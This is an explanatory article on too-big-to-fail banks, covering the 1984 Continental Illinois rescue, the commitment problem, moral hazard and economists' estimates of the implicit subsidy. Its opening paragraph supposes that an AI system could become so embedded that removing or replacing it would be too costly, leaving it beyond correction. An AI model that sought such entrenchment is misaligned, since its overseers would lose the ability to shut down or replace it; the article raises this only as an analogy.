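# Too-Big-to-Fail Banks, Implicit Guarantees and the Comparison with AI Systems That Are Costly to Remove

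## What does it mean for a bank to be too big to fail?

A bank is too big to fail when its disorderly failure would do so much damage that people expect the government to prevent it. When lenders count on a rescue that no law or contract promises, economists say they have an implicit guarantee. The phrase came into common use in 1984, after American regulators rescued Continental Illinois, then the country's seventh-largest bank, and protected all its lenders.

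Too-big-to-fail banks serve as a comparison for artificial intelligence because an AI system could end up in a similar position. If enough hospitals, firms and government offices came to depend on one system, removing it (switching it off, withdrawing it or replacing it) might be so disruptive or expensive that nobody would do it even with good reason, and its developer could come to count on that. There are decades of evidence from banking on how such an expectation forms and affects behaviour, but that evidence has to be understood in the context of banking first.

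### How a bank runs out of money

Banks borrow for short periods and lend for long ones. Suppose a bank has lent $100 million to companies, repayable over several years. Shareholders provided $5 million of that, which is the bank's capital. The bank borrowed the other $95 million, and most of its lenders can ask for their money back tomorrow or within a few weeks. Some are ordinary depositors. Others are companies, investment funds or other banks that have lent it cash for a month at a slightly higher interest rate. On a normal day, only a few lenders withdraw their money, and new ones replace them.

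A run starts when many of a bank's lenders want their money back at once. The bank cannot call in a five-year loan to a factory at short notice, so it pays the first lenders in the queue out of its small stock of cash and has nothing left for the rest. Each lender therefore has a reason to withdraw before the others, even one who thinks the bank is basically sound but worries about what the others will do.

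A bank can be short of cash without being insolvent. If $8 million of the invented bank's loans go bad, it has $92 million of assets against $95 million of debts, so it is insolvent, and more time won't fix that. If the loans are all good but lenders want $30 million back this week, the bank is solvent but short of cash, and a central bank can lend it the money until the panic passes. The two are hard to tell apart in a real crisis, because loans that a bank sells in a hurry fetch less than they are worth, and outsiders can't see how many will turn out bad.

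Deposit insurance removes the reason to run for only some of a bank's lenders. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency funded by bank fees, repays depositors of a failed bank up to a limit, which was $100,000 in 1984. Anyone with more than that, and anyone who lent in some other form, has to wait while a liquidator sells the bank's assets and may not get all their money back. This exposure was meant to make large lenders watch the bank and, as it took more risk, charge it more or withdraw their money. Economists call this pressure market discipline.

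### Continental Illinois, 1984

In the mid-1970s Continental's managers set out to make it one of the biggest lenders to American business, and they succeeded. Its commercial and industrial loans grew from about $5 billion in 1976 to more than $14 billion in 1981, according to the FDIC's *Continental Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"* (1997). None of the other nine largest American banks grew as fast. Stock analysts admired the bank, and in March 1982 Fitch still gave it a AAA rating, the highest possible.

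Continental's weak point was its funding. Illinois law barred banks from opening branches, so Continental worked from a single building in Chicago and had few household savers. It borrowed from other banks, money market funds and large companies, largely through the eurodollar market, where banks take dollar deposits outside the United States. Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois* (2023) reports that insured deposits made up only about 15 percent of the bank's liabilities by the time of the rescue. In his *Statement on Federal Assistance to Continental Illinois Corporation* (1984), FDIC chairman William Isaac told Congress that the bank had to raise around $8 billion every day, about a fifth of its funding, just to keep its total funding from falling.

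Continental's trouble began with Penn Square, a bank in an Oklahoma City shopping centre that made speculative oil and gas loans and sold them to bigger banks. Continental had bought about $1 billion of them. When Penn Square failed in July 1982, the FDIC paid off the insured depositors and liquidated the bank. Merging Penn Square into another bank might have forced the FDIC to buy back many of the loans, which would have spared Continental much of its loss. Isaac later said the agency decided against a merger partly because it wanted the big banks' managers and shareholders to answer for their own mistakes. Continental's share price fell that month to about 62 percent below its level a year earlier. American lenders grew wary, and the bank borrowed more from foreign ones, at higher rates. By the spring of 1984 it had $2.3 billion of loans that borrowers were not repaying as agreed.

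Around May 7, 1984, rumours spread that Continental Illinois was about to fail. The bank called one such story "totally preposterous". On May 10 the Comptroller of the Currency, C. T. Conover, whose office supervised national banks, took the unusual step of saying publicly that he knew of no significant change in the bank's operations to justify the rumours. Seven days later, according to the House Banking Committee staff report *Continental Illinois National Bank* (1985), he wrote to the FDIC that the bank might become unable to pay its debts as they fell due.

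*Can a Bank Run Be Stopped?* (Carlson and Rose, 2016) uses daily figures for Continental's borrowing and finds that private lenders pulled out about $10 billion, roughly 30 percent of the bank's funding, between May 8 and May 17. The paper compares this with Washington Mutual, which lost 10 percent of its deposits in about two weeks during one of the two worst runs on traditional American banks in 2008. Continental borrowed heavily from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, and on May 14 it announced a $4.5 billion credit line from sixteen large banks, but the run continued.

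On May 17 the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the Comptroller acted together to support Continental. The FDIC lent $1.5 billion and a group of banks lent another $500 million, with both loans ranking behind the claims of depositors. The Federal Reserve said it would meet any extraordinary need for cash, and a larger group of banks raised the credit line to $5.3 billion. Most important, the FDIC gave an assurance that "all depositors and other general creditors of the bank will be fully protected". About $3 billion of Continental's debts were already insured, and the assurance extended protection to the other $30 billion.

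Lenders kept leaving, but more slowly. Carlson and Rose count another $7 billion of withdrawals between May 17 and late July, and offer several explanations. The guarantee was one sentence in a press release, with no detail on how or when the FDIC would pay. Some lenders feared a delay in payment rather than a loss. Others did not want to explain to their superiors, or show in published accounts, that they still had money in a bank widely known to be in trouble. The public agencies and the supporting banks replaced the lenders who left, and by the end of August they were supplying nearly half of Continental's funding.

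No buyer offered to take the bank without large help from the FDIC. On July 26 the agencies announced a permanent plan. The FDIC took over bad loans carried on Continental's books at $4.5 billion and, in exchange, assumed $3.5 billion of the bank's debt to the Federal Reserve. The bank booked the $1 billion difference as a loss. The FDIC then put in $1 billion of new capital in return for the right to 80 percent of the parent company's shares.

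The old shareholders kept the remaining 20 percent at first. If the FDIC lost more than $800 million on the loans, it could buy all their shares for a thousandth of a cent each, or about $400 in total. It did lose that much, and it bought the shares. Top managers and most of the board lost their jobs, though House Banking Committee staff complained that several senior officers left with lucrative severance deals. Uninsured depositors and other creditors lost nothing. The parent company's bondholders also lost nothing, although the FDIC had not set out to help them, because the company's existing debt contracts prevented the agency from putting its capital directly into the bank. The FDIC's final cost was about $1.1 billion, or some 3 percent of Continental's assets.

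A bailout can spare a firm's creditors without sparing its owners, and this one did, as a commentator at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, points out. Isaac insisted that "there has been no bailout", since owners and managers had fared as they would in a failure. That is fair for owners and managers, but it leaves out the creditors. The FDIC acknowledges in its history that "too big to liquidate" would have been more accurate than "too big to fail".

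Isaac's other defence was that Continental was solvent, with $2.2 billion of capital and reserves on its books in May. This looks weaker in hindsight, because loan losses eventually wiped out the shareholders' entire stake. The bank was far closer to insolvency than its accounts showed, but nobody could have known that for certain during the week of the run. Decisions about rescuing banks are usually made under this kind of uncertainty.

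### Would other banks have fallen?

The case for rescuing Continental was that its failure could spread to other banks, which is called contagion. Continental cleared cheques and held balances for smaller banks across the Midwest. Almost 2,300 of these banks had close to $6 billion in it altogether. By the FDIC's count, 66 had more than their entire capital at Continental, and another 113 had between half and all of theirs there. A total loss would have made the 66 insolvent.

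A total loss was never likely, though. House staff objected that the FDIC's figures ignored the insured first $100,000 of each deposit and what the small banks would have recovered as a liquidator sold Continental's loans. Isaac replied that he had never claimed all these banks would fail. He thought they would probably have lost more than $1 billion in total, enough to make a number of them fail, and that their money would have been frozen for years. His worry about frozen money is harder to dismiss than the one about losses, because a small bank that cannot withdraw an amount equal to half its capital may face a run even if it eventually recovers most of the money.

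According to Isaac's testimony, the FDIC would also have needed a month or more just to pay Continental's 850,000 insured depositors.

Regulators also feared that lenders would next pull their money from other big banks with shaky loans. A week after the rescue package, Manufacturers Hanover's shares fell 11 percent in a day on rumours that it was having trouble raising funds. Carlson and Rose identify a further risk, through money market funds, that got less attention at the time. Four of these funds, which promise investors ready access to their cash, each had more than $100 million in Continental, and at one fund this was about 7 percent of its assets. If Continental had failed, a fund that exposed would very probably have had to report a loss, and money market funds were also lending to many other big banks.

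Later economists looked for contagion in market prices and found mostly weak signs of it. Carlson and Rose review studies by Wall and Peterson and by Swary on the shares of other large American banks, and by Jayanti and Whyte on the shares of foreign banks. Those studies found little evidence that bank shares began to move together more closely. Interest rates provide some evidence of contagion, because the gap between the rate other banks paid on large deposits and the rate on Treasury bills widened during the run.

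The share-price results are weaker evidence than they may seem. Investors had seen the government rescue sizeable banks before, and the guarantee came within ten days. Calm prices at other banks could mean that Continental's failure would have been harmless, or that nobody expected the authorities to allow it. The data are consistent with both explanations. Fernand St Germain, who chaired the House Banking Committee, was confident of the first, telling reporters that "the banking system would have survived", according to the Associated Press' *House Panel Claims U.S. Won't Let Big Banks Fail* (1985). He may have been right. The exposures of the small banks and the money funds make serious damage plausible, but they don't show that a general collapse was likely.

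The argument about rescues depends more on what the officials could have known in the middle of May than on who was right. They faced a risk of disaster that they could not measure, while the cost of a rescue looked manageable.

### Eleven banks and a nickname

On September 19, 1984, Conover defended the rescue before St Germain's subcommittee. He said that losses for creditors could have caused a national or even an international crisis. St Germain asked whether he could foresee letting any of the country's eleven largest banks fail. Conover conceded that he could not, because "we don't have a way right now" to handle the aftermath. He added that he would have preferred it otherwise. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the government would not currently let any of the eleven fail.

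Stewart McKinney, a Republican congressman from Connecticut, interrupted to say, "We have a new kind of bank," called too big to fail, "and it is a wonderful bank." Newspapers had used the phrase since at least July, as Carlson and Rose note, but this exchange established it in public debate.

The government was rescuing large banks before they were called "too big to fail." It had put capital into Continental itself in 1933, and in 1980 the FDIC had lent $325 million to keep First Pennsylvania Bank open. Conover added something close to a list of the banks the government would protect. A treasurer with $10 million to deposit could now infer that eleven banks were safe at any amount and that several thousand others were safe only up to $100,000.

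### The commitment problem

Officials did not want this result. In 1983 the FDIC had begun testing the "modified payoff" to make large depositors careful again. When a bank failed, its uninsured depositors got an immediate advance based on what the bank's assets would probably fetch, and bore the rest of the loss. Isaac told Congress that the FDIC had used this method in 9 of the 17 bank failures between March 16 and May 11, 1984. On May 17 the FDIC guaranteed all of Continental's creditors.

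A government may promise never to rescue a bank and then rescue it, because once the bank is in trouble, a rescue can cost less than letting it fail. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that rescuing a certain bank would cost $50 billion and that letting it fail in disorder would cost the economy $200 billion. Before any trouble, the government wants lenders to believe that it will never pay, since frightened lenders would keep the bank careful, so it announces that there will be no rescues. If the bank gets into trouble anyway, the announcement can do no more good, and any government that cares about the cost will pay $50 billion to avoid losing $200 billion. Lenders can work this out in advance, so they don't believe the announcement.

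This is a commitment problem. The government cannot make its promise credible because everyone can see that breaking it will be cheaper when the time comes. A tougher-sounding promise or new officials would not help much, since the costs would still be 50 and 200. A speaker in *Lessons of the Eighties*, a panel at an FDIC symposium, observed that when financial trouble struck around the world in that decade, every country's government stepped in to protect its large banks. This is roughly what one would expect if costs, rather than national temperament, drive the decision.

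A rescue also encourages lenders to expect the next one, and a far-sighted government would count that future harm as part of the cost. But if the harm comes to $60 billion, a rescue costs $110 billion in all and is still the better choice. The harm would have to exceed $150 billion before the government let the bank fail. The legislature could forbid rescues by law, but it could also lift the ban, and when a bank was failing it would face the same two costs.

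That leaves two ways to change the outcome. The government can make failure less damaging, for example by reducing how much money other banks have at stake and helping customers move elsewhere quickly. Or it can find a way to make lenders take losses while the bank's essential services keep running, which prevents the damage. The table illustrates each with invented numbers, in billions of dollars.

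| Situation | Cost of rescue | Cost of disorderly failure | Cost of imposing losses in an orderly way | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 50 | 200 | no method exists | Rescue |
| Failure made less damaging | 50 | 40 | no method exists | Let the bank fail |
| A working way to impose losses | 50 | 200 | 30 | Impose losses |

In the second and third rows, the government would gain by letting lenders lose money. Lenders can see this, so a promise to let them take losses becomes believable. Conover said regulators had no way to manage a failure like Continental's, which puts the bank in the first row. The modified payoff was an attempt to reach the third row, but Isaac said the FDIC could not yet have administered it at a bank of Continental's size.

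### What the expectation does to lenders and banks

An expected rescue lowers what a bank pays to borrow. Suppose lenders think a bank has a 5 percent chance of failing within the year, and expect to lose 40 cents on the dollar if it fails without a rescue. Their expected loss is 0.05 × 0.40, or 2 percent, so they ask for about two percentage points more than a safe government bond pays. If they assign probability *p* to a rescue, the extra interest they need falls to (1 − *p*) × 2 percentage points, which is 0.2 points at *p* = 0.9. The bank saves the difference. Economists have spent years trying to estimate how large that saving has been in practice.

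Cheap borrowing can then change what the bank does. Suppose the invented bank from earlier, with $100 million of assets, $95 million of debt and $5 million of capital, is offered a gamble with an even chance of gaining $10 million or losing $14 million. The gamble loses $2 million on average, so nobody should take it.

The shareholders, however, gain $2.5 million on average. They gain $10 million if the gamble succeeds, but if it fails they lose only the $5 million they have, and the other $9 million falls on someone else. Lenders who saw that they had an even chance of losing that $9 million would demand an extra $9 million of interest if the gamble succeeded, since the bank could pay it only then. The shareholders would then gain $1 million or lose $5 million, an average loss of $2 million, so they would turn the gamble down. Lenders who expect a rescue don't ask for the extra interest,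 so the shareholders take the gamble and the public bears an average loss of $4.5 million.

This is moral hazard: taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. It arises even when the rescue wipes out the shareholders, as in this example and in the FDIC's rescue of Continental, because shareholders still keep the gains if the gamble succeeds and the bank's lenders have no reason to object. Wiping out the shareholders does discourage managers who fear for their jobs from taking such risks.

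In 1985, the House Banking Committee's staff wrote that a slow bank failure is as good as no failure for a large depositor, because the government's support gives him time to withdraw all his money. They expected big funds to move to the biggest banks, which would then raise money more cheaply than their rivals. Smaller banks soon wanted the same protection. The Minneapolis Fed's *The Alarming Costs of Preventing Bank Runs* (1991) reported that between 1985 and 1990 over 99 percent of the uninsured deposits at failed institutions received full protection.

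It is hard to say how far Continental's lenders had relaxed about its risks before the run. Carlson and Rose compare it with the rest of the twenty largest American banks in March 1984. Borrowers were behind on 9.2 percent of Continental's loans, against 3.6 percent at the median bank, yet the average interest it paid was roughly in line with the others. Its lenders may have been counting on a rescue, or they may have kept their loans to it very short and planned to leave at the first bad news, as many of them did.

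Isaac stressed this second point, noting that Franklin National Bank in 1974 and First Pennsylvania in 1980 had also suffered runs, even though it was commonly believed that the authorities would never let depositors at a sizeable bank lose money. An implicit guarantee can therefore be strong enough to keep borrowing cheap for years but too weak to stop lenders from pulling out in a panic. This is about the worst combination possible, because the bank faces little pressure while it is taking on risk and then faces all of it in one week, when it can no longer change anything.

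### The 1991 law and deliberate uncertainty

Before 1991 the FDIC could rescue a bank at almost any price. A 1950 law required it to weigh the cost of a rescue against that of a liquidation, but cost did not matter if the FDIC judged the bank "essential" to its community. The drafters seem to have had local banking services in mind. In Continental's case, the FDIC's lawyers interpreted "community" to include the whole national banking system, which House staff thought Congress had never intended.

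After a wave of bank failures had drained the deposit insurance fund, Congress tightened the rules in the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991 (FDICIA). The act required the FDIC to resolve each failed bank in the way that cost the fund least, and barred it from protecting uninsured depositors or other creditors if doing so would add to the fund's losses. It also discouraged the Federal Reserve from keeping a nearly insolvent bank open with long loans, by making it liable to the FDIC for any extra losses caused by lending past a five-day limit.

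Some members of Congress wanted to end the protection of uninsured depositors altogether, but most regulators and many legislators did not. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, argued that the authorities would have to protect all depositors at some large banks for the sake of the wider economy. The act therefore kept an exception for systemic risk, the danger that one failure spreads through the financial system. Using it requires the approval of two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board, and a decision by the Treasury secretary after consulting the president. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, must then review the decision, and other banks must repay the insurance fund through a special charge.

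The act made a large difference for ordinary failures. According to FDIC figures, uninsured depositors went without full protection in 19 percent of failures and rescues from 1986 through 1991, most of them at small banks, and in 62 percent from 1992 through 1994. The 1997 history also quotes an economist who thought the law had "substantially reduced the likelihood of future large bank bailouts", though this was untested because no very large bank had failed since.

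The worked example gives some reason for caution about that forecast. The votes and audits make a rescue more embarrassing and slower to arrange, which raises its cost somewhat above 50, but they don't reduce the 200 cost of letting the bank fail. A least-cost rule constrains the government when a failure would do little damage, and in those cases it already had little reason to rescue the bank. The exception applies to the largest banks, where the temptation to rescue is greatest, and regulators did use emergency guarantees again in 2008. Leaving the exception out might not have changed much, since a frightened Congress could have quickly written one.

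Regulators had also tried another remedy, keeping lenders uncertain about which banks would be rescued. E. Gerald Corrigan, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, proposed what he called "constructive ambiguity", in which the authorities would never say which banks they would save. Under the pricing formula, if lenders put the chance of a rescue at one half, they still ask for one of the two percentage points, so some market discipline survives.

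But lenders base that estimate on the damage a failure would do, which officials can't hide by staying silent. L. William Seidman, who followed Isaac as head of the FDIC, recalled that the agencies agreed to Corrigan's policy but the markets still believed the largest banks "would always be known as too big to fail". Ambiguity probably had more effect for mid-sized banks, where either a rescue or a failure could have been the less damaging choice.

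Vagueness about a guarantee also causes problems in a crisis. Continental's trouble after May 17 came partly from lenders' uncertainty about what the FDIC's one-sentence assurance covered, and Carlson and Rose conclude that the agency should spell out any future guarantee in detail. Officials who stay vague in good years to keep lenders cautious therefore have to become clear at the right moment in a crisis to calm them, in public and usually over a weekend. Lenders who have seen officials do this once will expect them to do it again in the next crisis.

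## How much was the implicit guarantee worth?

An implicit guarantee has no contract or market price, so economists infer its value from banks' borrowing costs, credit ratings and share prices. For the years before the reforms that followed the 2008 crisis, most estimates put the largest American banks' saving on borrowing between 5 and 40 basis points a year in normal times (a basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point), and much higher in 2009. The range is wide partly because the methods also pick up other advantages of being large, and economists disagree about how much of the saving those explain.

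### What a lender charges

The credit spread on a bank's bond is the extra interest it pays over a safe government bond of the same length. The pricing rule from the previous section can be written in general form, with *d* for the chance that the bank fails within the year, *L* for the share of their money that lenders lose if nobody rescues it, and *p* for the chance of a rescue:

spread ≈ *d* × *L* × (1 − *p*).

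Suppose a bank has a 2 percent chance of failing in a given year, and its lenders would lose 50 percent if it did. With no prospect of a rescue, the spread is 0.02 × 0.5, or 100 basis points. If lenders think a rescue is 80 percent likely, they bear only a fifth of the risk and the spread falls to 20 basis points. The 80 basis points saved are the funding-cost subsidy, worth $4 billion a year on $500 billion of uninsured debt.

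The saving equals *d* × *L* × *p*, so it depends on how risky the bank looks as well as on how likely lenders think a government rescue is. In a calm year, when lenders put the chance of failure at 0.1 percent, the same 80 percent chance of rescue saves the bank only 4 basis points, or $200 million. *Implicit Subsidies for Very Large Banks* (Elliott 2014) notes that the subsidy would be zero if investors did not believe the bank could default. A small subsidy in a boom is therefore weak evidence of whether lenders expect a rescue.

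The formula also yields a second test, based on how much a bank's spread rises when the bank takes more risk. Suppose its chance of failing rises from 2 to 3 percent. Without a guarantee, its spread rises from 100 to 150 basis points, but with the 80 percent chance of rescue it rises only from 20 to 30. A big bank may borrow cheaply because it is safe or because its bonds are easy to sell, but lenders would still charge it more as it became riskier. If its spread barely moves, a guarantee is a more likely explanation.

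Actual spreads are higher than the formula implies because lenders dislike risk and want more than their average loss as compensation, especially for losses that would come during a general crisis. For the same reason, a guarantee can save a bank more than the government expects to pay out.

### After the Comptroller's testimony

In September 1984, Comptroller Conover told Congress that he could not foresee letting any of the eleven largest banks fail, which allowed economists to test whether investors cared. *Estimating the extent of the ‘too big to fail’ problem* (Siegert and Willison, 2015), a review for the Bank of England, describes two studies of what happened next.

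O'Hara and Shaw (1990) looked at share prices on the day *The Wall Street Journal* ran its story, the day after the hearing, because the newswire's account had left out the remark. Shares in the banks the story pointed to rose 1.3 percent. Continental's own shares did not move that day, as one would expect, since the government had already rescued it. The 1.3 percent is a one-off gain rather than an annual saving. It is best read as a minimum because it reflects only what investors had not already guessed, although one day's prices for eleven banks are thin evidence.

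Shareholders gained from the guarantee, despite what happened to Continental's, because cheaper borrowing raises profits for as long as the bank survives. In some rescues, the old shareholders also keep a diluted stake when they would otherwise have had nothing.

Morgan and Stiroh (2005) compared the bonds of the eleven banks named in the testimony with those of other banks. In the nine quarters after the testimony, the eleven banks' credit ratings fell by about 1.1 notches, or steps on the rating scale, against 2.2 for other banks. Their bond yields also fell by 32 basis points relative to the others, but that difference could have been chance. Lenders became much stricter about risk at other banks, while their treatment of the eleven hardly changed. Before the testimony, a rating one notch worse added 14.5 basis points to a bank's spread in both groups. Afterwards it added 40 basis points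 at other banks and 15 at the eleven.

Morgan and Stiroh found the same flatter response in data from 1993 to 1998, after Congress passed the 1991 law meant to make rescues rare. Flannery and Sorescu (1996) found more encouraging evidence about that law. According to Elliott's summary, they found that spreads on American banks' subordinated debt, which takes losses before other debt, did not reflect risk in the early-to-mid 1980s but did by the early 1990s. Both results could be partly right if lenders had become more careful about banks in general but not about the few largest.

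### Large borrowers against small ones

The most direct way to estimate the guarantee's value is to compare what large and small banks pay to borrow. According to Elliott, Baker and McArthur (2009) found that banks with more than $100 billion of assets paid 29 basis points less than smaller banks from 2000 to 2007, and 78 basis points less between late 2008 and mid-2009.

Baker and McArthur treated the rise as the effect of the bailouts. This assumes that the difference in risk between large and small banks stayed the same through a banking crisis, which is hard to believe. Noss and Sowerbutts (2012) point out in *The implicit subsidy of banks* that the method also misses part of the guarantee. If lenders already expected rescues before 2008, the rise measures only how much the guarantee grew.

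Jacewitz and Pogach made a neater comparison, between two kinds of account at the same bank. Until late 2008, deposit insurance covered an account of $25,000 in full but not one above $100,000. The extra interest a bank paid on the larger account should therefore reflect its depositors' fear of losing money, while the quality of its branches and services should affect both accounts alike. From 2006 to 2008, this premium was almost 40 basis points lower at banks with more than $200 billion of assets.

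Their own checks cast some doubt on this. Kroszner (2013), in *A Review of Bank Funding Cost Differentials*, points out that a gap of 9 basis points remained when the insurance limit rose to $250,000 and covered both accounts. They also found a gap of 21 basis points when they lowered the size cutoff to $10 billion of assets, even though few people expected the government to rescue banks of that size. Wealthy depositors may accept a lower rate at a larger bank because its services make up for it.

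Acharya, Anginer and Warburton (2014) made the most thorough attempt to measure this in *The End of Market Discipline?*. They collected month-end spreads on bonds traded in the United States from 1990 to 2012, issued by more than 300 financial firms and about 1,000 other companies. They classed a financial firm as large if it was in the top tenth by assets in a given year. They measured risk mainly by distance to default, the gap between the value of a firm's assets and its debts, divided by how much the asset value typically swings. They tested whether large firms paid less to borrow than small ones after allowing for this risk, the terms of the bond, and the firm's profits and borrowing.

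Large firms paid less to borrow, by about 30 basis points a year on average and by more than 100 in 2009. Multiplying each year's saving by the large firms' uninsured liabilities gave a subsidy of around $30 billion a year, with a peak of over $150 billion in 2009. The saving was concentrated in the largest tenth of firms, and those between the 60th and 90th percentiles by size had no statistically significant advantage. Risk fell with size across the sample, but the largest tenth did not stand out as less risky.

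The dollar figures are much rougher than the estimates in basis points. Acharya and colleagues calculated them by applying a saving measured on bonds to every uninsured liability, though they acknowledge that investors may expect different protection for different debts. Kroszner notes more generally that large and small banks fund themselves in very different ways, so a saving on one kind of debt should be applied only to that kind. For example, a lender who holds good collateral doesn't need a rescue as much.

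A later version of the study, Acharya, Anginer and Warburton's *The End of Market Discipline?* (2022), applied the second test to a larger set of bonds, covering 1990 to 2011. It found that a 10 percent rise in risk raised spreads by 4.6 percent at financial firms on average, but by only 0.85 percent at the largest. The weaker response was limited to the ten biggest firms and did not extend to those ranked eleventh to twentieth. Large companies outside finance showed no such pattern, so size alone is unlikely to explain it.

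The simple formula predicts no difference between these percentage changes. A fixed chance of rescue cuts the spread by the same proportion at every level of risk, so a 10 percent rise in *d* should still raise it by 10 percent. But real spreads also include compensation for things a rescue doesn't affect, such as the difficulty of selling a bond quickly. Suppose that part is 50 basis points. In the example above, a 10 percent rise in *d* would then raise the unprotected bank's spread from 150 to 160 basis points, or 7 percent, and the protected bank's from 70 to 72, or 3 percent. The gap in the data is wider, which suggests that lenders either saw a high chance of rescue or thought a rescue became more likely as a firm got into trouble.

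### Bear Stearns, Lehman and TARP

Three events in 2008 each took only days to change what lenders could expect from the government, too little time for the banks' underlying businesses to have changed much. In March the Federal Reserve arranged and subsidised a takeover of Bear Stearns, a failing investment bank, which protected its creditors. In September the government let another investment bank, Lehman Brothers, go bankrupt. In October Congress passed the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), which the Treasury used to put capital into banks.

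Acharya and colleagues compared spreads in the five trading days before and after each event. The largest firms' spreads fell by more than 100 basis points relative to smaller firms' after the Bear Stearns rescue, and again after the House of Representatives passed the revised TARP bill. They rose by more than 100 basis points on the same measure after Lehman's bankruptcy. The large firms' spreads also became more sensitive to risk after Lehman and less sensitive after the rescues, as the formula predicts.

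TARP is the weakest evidence of the three, because new capital makes a bank safer whatever lenders think about later rescues. Lehman's failure has a similar problem, since it directly hurt Lehman's creditors, many of which were large firms. The results held when Acharya and colleagues accounted for firms that had declared such losses. That doesn't rule out indirect damage, but it would be quite a coincidence for the indirect effects to match the expected pattern in all three cases.

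Another comparison shows that lenders did not treat an implicit guarantee as certain, even while rescues were under way. From October 2008 the FDIC guaranteed some new bonds for a fee, and sixteen firms in the 2022 study had both guaranteed and ordinary bonds outstanding. Acharya and colleagues compared the two kinds for the same firm on the same day and found that spreads were about 90 percent lower on the guaranteed bonds.

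Share returns provide evidence over a longer period. If a rescue would protect shareholders from the very worst outcomes, they should accept a lower average return. Gandhi and Lustig found that large American banks did have a lower cost of equity, and suggested that expected bailouts were the reason. Siegert and Willison object that the result does not show whether shareholders value the protection itself or the cheaper debt, and that it cannot be used to estimate the subsidy. Minton, Stulz and Taboada (2019), reviewed by Acharya and colleagues, find no sign that investors value large banks more highly than other firms. Share prices are probably weaker evidence about the guarantee than bond prices, because they also depend on everything else that affects a bank's profits.

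### Reading the subsidy from credit ratings

Rating agencies used to give many banks two grades, one for the bank's own strength and a higher one that allowed for government help. The difference is the ratings uplift. Suppose a bank would rate A− alone and A+ with support, and that A− bonds pay 40 basis points more than A+ bonds. The uplift would then save the bank $200 million a year on $50 billion of debt.

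This method allows for differences in risk between banks and doesn't assume that every bank above some size is protected, but it does assume that investors price a bond by the higher grade. Ueda and di Mauro used it on around 800 banks in many countries and estimated a saving of 60 basis points at the end of 2007 and 80 at the end of 2009. Those averages are surprisingly high, because most banks in the sample were probably not too big to fail.

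Noss and Sowerbutts applied the method to four British banks: Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds and Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS). Their estimate rose from less than £5 billion in 2007 to over £120 billion in 2009, then fell to about £40 billion in 2010. Part of the rise came from the rating agencies, which had seen almost no need for government support in 2007. The estimate fell by two-thirds in 2010 because investors no longer charged weakly rated firms so much more than strong ones. The agencies' view of a rescue played no part in the fall, since the average uplift was the same in 2009 and 2010.

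The 2009 figure is hard to interpret. Siegert and Willison calculate that it implies a saving of 630 basis points, but Lloyds and RBS were by then receiving explicit government support, so the estimate partly measures an actual rescue.

Researchers disagree about whether investors believed the uplift. Kroszner compared the price of insurance against default by the six biggest American banks with the price for other firms of the same grade. In the second half of 2012, the banks' insurance was priced like that of firms with the banks' lower, stand-alone grade, as though the uplift didn't exist. Studies of earlier years found that investors did rely on it. Acharya and colleagues included both grades in their analysis of spreads and found that the grade with support helped explain them, while the stand-alone grade added nothing. Keppo and Yang, who studied 1990 to 2011, found that investors gave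 the uplift more weight than the bank's own strength. Investors may well have stopped relying on the uplift after the crisis, when the agencies were warning that they might remove it.

### The guarantee as an option

Another approach estimates what the government should expect to pay by treating the guarantee like a put option, which is the right to sell something at a fixed price. A put option pays off when the market price falls below that price. Similarly, if a guaranteed bank's assets fall below the level it needs to stay open, the government makes up the difference.

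Suppose a banking system has assets of 100 and needs 98.5 to stay open. There is a 90 percent chance that it ends the year above that level, an 8 percent chance that it falls short by 2, and a 2 percent chance that it falls short by 10. The expected payment is 0.08 × 2 plus 0.02 × 10, or 0.36. On £7 trillion of assets, that is about £25 billion. More than half of it comes from the larger shortfall, and there are few past disasters from which to judge how likely that is.

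Economists usually estimate these chances from movements in bank share prices or from the prices of options on those shares. For the same four British banks in 2010, Noss and Sowerbutts valued the guarantee at about £30 billion using past share prices and £120 billion using option prices. Option prices reflect investors' expectations, but frightened investors also overpay for protection against a crash, which makes a crash look more likely than it is.

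The consultancy Oxera used this approach in 2011 and valued the British subsidy at only £5.9 billion. Noss and Sowerbutts reran its models with different assumptions. The table gives the results in billions of pounds.

| How bank assets can move | What the government pays | 5% interest rate | 1.2% interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothly | The shortfall at the end of the year | 5.9 | 41.0 |
| Smoothly | The worst shortfall during the year | 30.1 | 89.6 |
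| With sudden jumps | The shortfall at the end of the year | 8.7 | 58.8 |
| With sudden jumps | The worst shortfall during the year | 42.4 | 122.5 |

The interest rate matters so much because bank assets in the models grow at the safe rate. If the banks start 1.5 percent above the danger line and their assets grow by 5 percent, their cushion is about 6.5 percent by the end of the year. At 1.2 percent growth, it is only 2.7 percent. One-year British government bonds paid about 1.2 percent in November 2010, so Oxera's rate was too high. Its assumption that the government would wait until the end of the year also looks unrealistic. But the £122.5 billion figure assumes that the government pays for the worst moment of the year and that banks have no chance to raise money themselves first.

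All these versions assume the government always steps in, so they cannot measure how likely lenders thought a rescue was. They also treat the government's payment as a gift, although a government that puts in capital usually receives shares and sometimes makes a profit on them.

In 2014, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) used a variant that does estimate the chance of a rescue. It used share prices to estimate how likely a bank was to fail, then compared the result with the price of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. If share prices imply a high risk of failure but the swaps are cheap, swap traders must expect someone to pay the bank's debts. The calculation assumes that a rescue doesn't benefit shareholders, which is doubtful if O'Hara and Shaw were right.

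The next table gives the main estimates in basis points. The IMF also tried the ratings method, and its figures in the table come from Siegert and Willison.

| Estimate | Before the crisis | Peak | End of 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and McArthur, US | 29 (2000–2007) | 78 (late 2008 to mid-2009) | – |
| Ueda and di Mauro, many countries | 60 (end of 2007) | 80 (end of 2009) | – |
| IMF, ratings, US | 5 | 30 (about 2010) | 15 |
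| IMF, ratings, euro area | 20 | 80 (about 2010) | 60 |
| IMF, shares and swaps, US | 5–10 | 90 (2009) | about 15 |
| IMF, shares and swaps, euro area | 5–10 | 45 (2009) | about 70 |

The two IMF methods' estimates of the American peak differ by a factor of three, but their estimates for 2013 are almost the same. Both methods put the euro area well above the United States by then. This is plausible, since European governments had a longer record of rescuing banks and the euro crisis had made their banks look weak.

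### How much of this was simply size?

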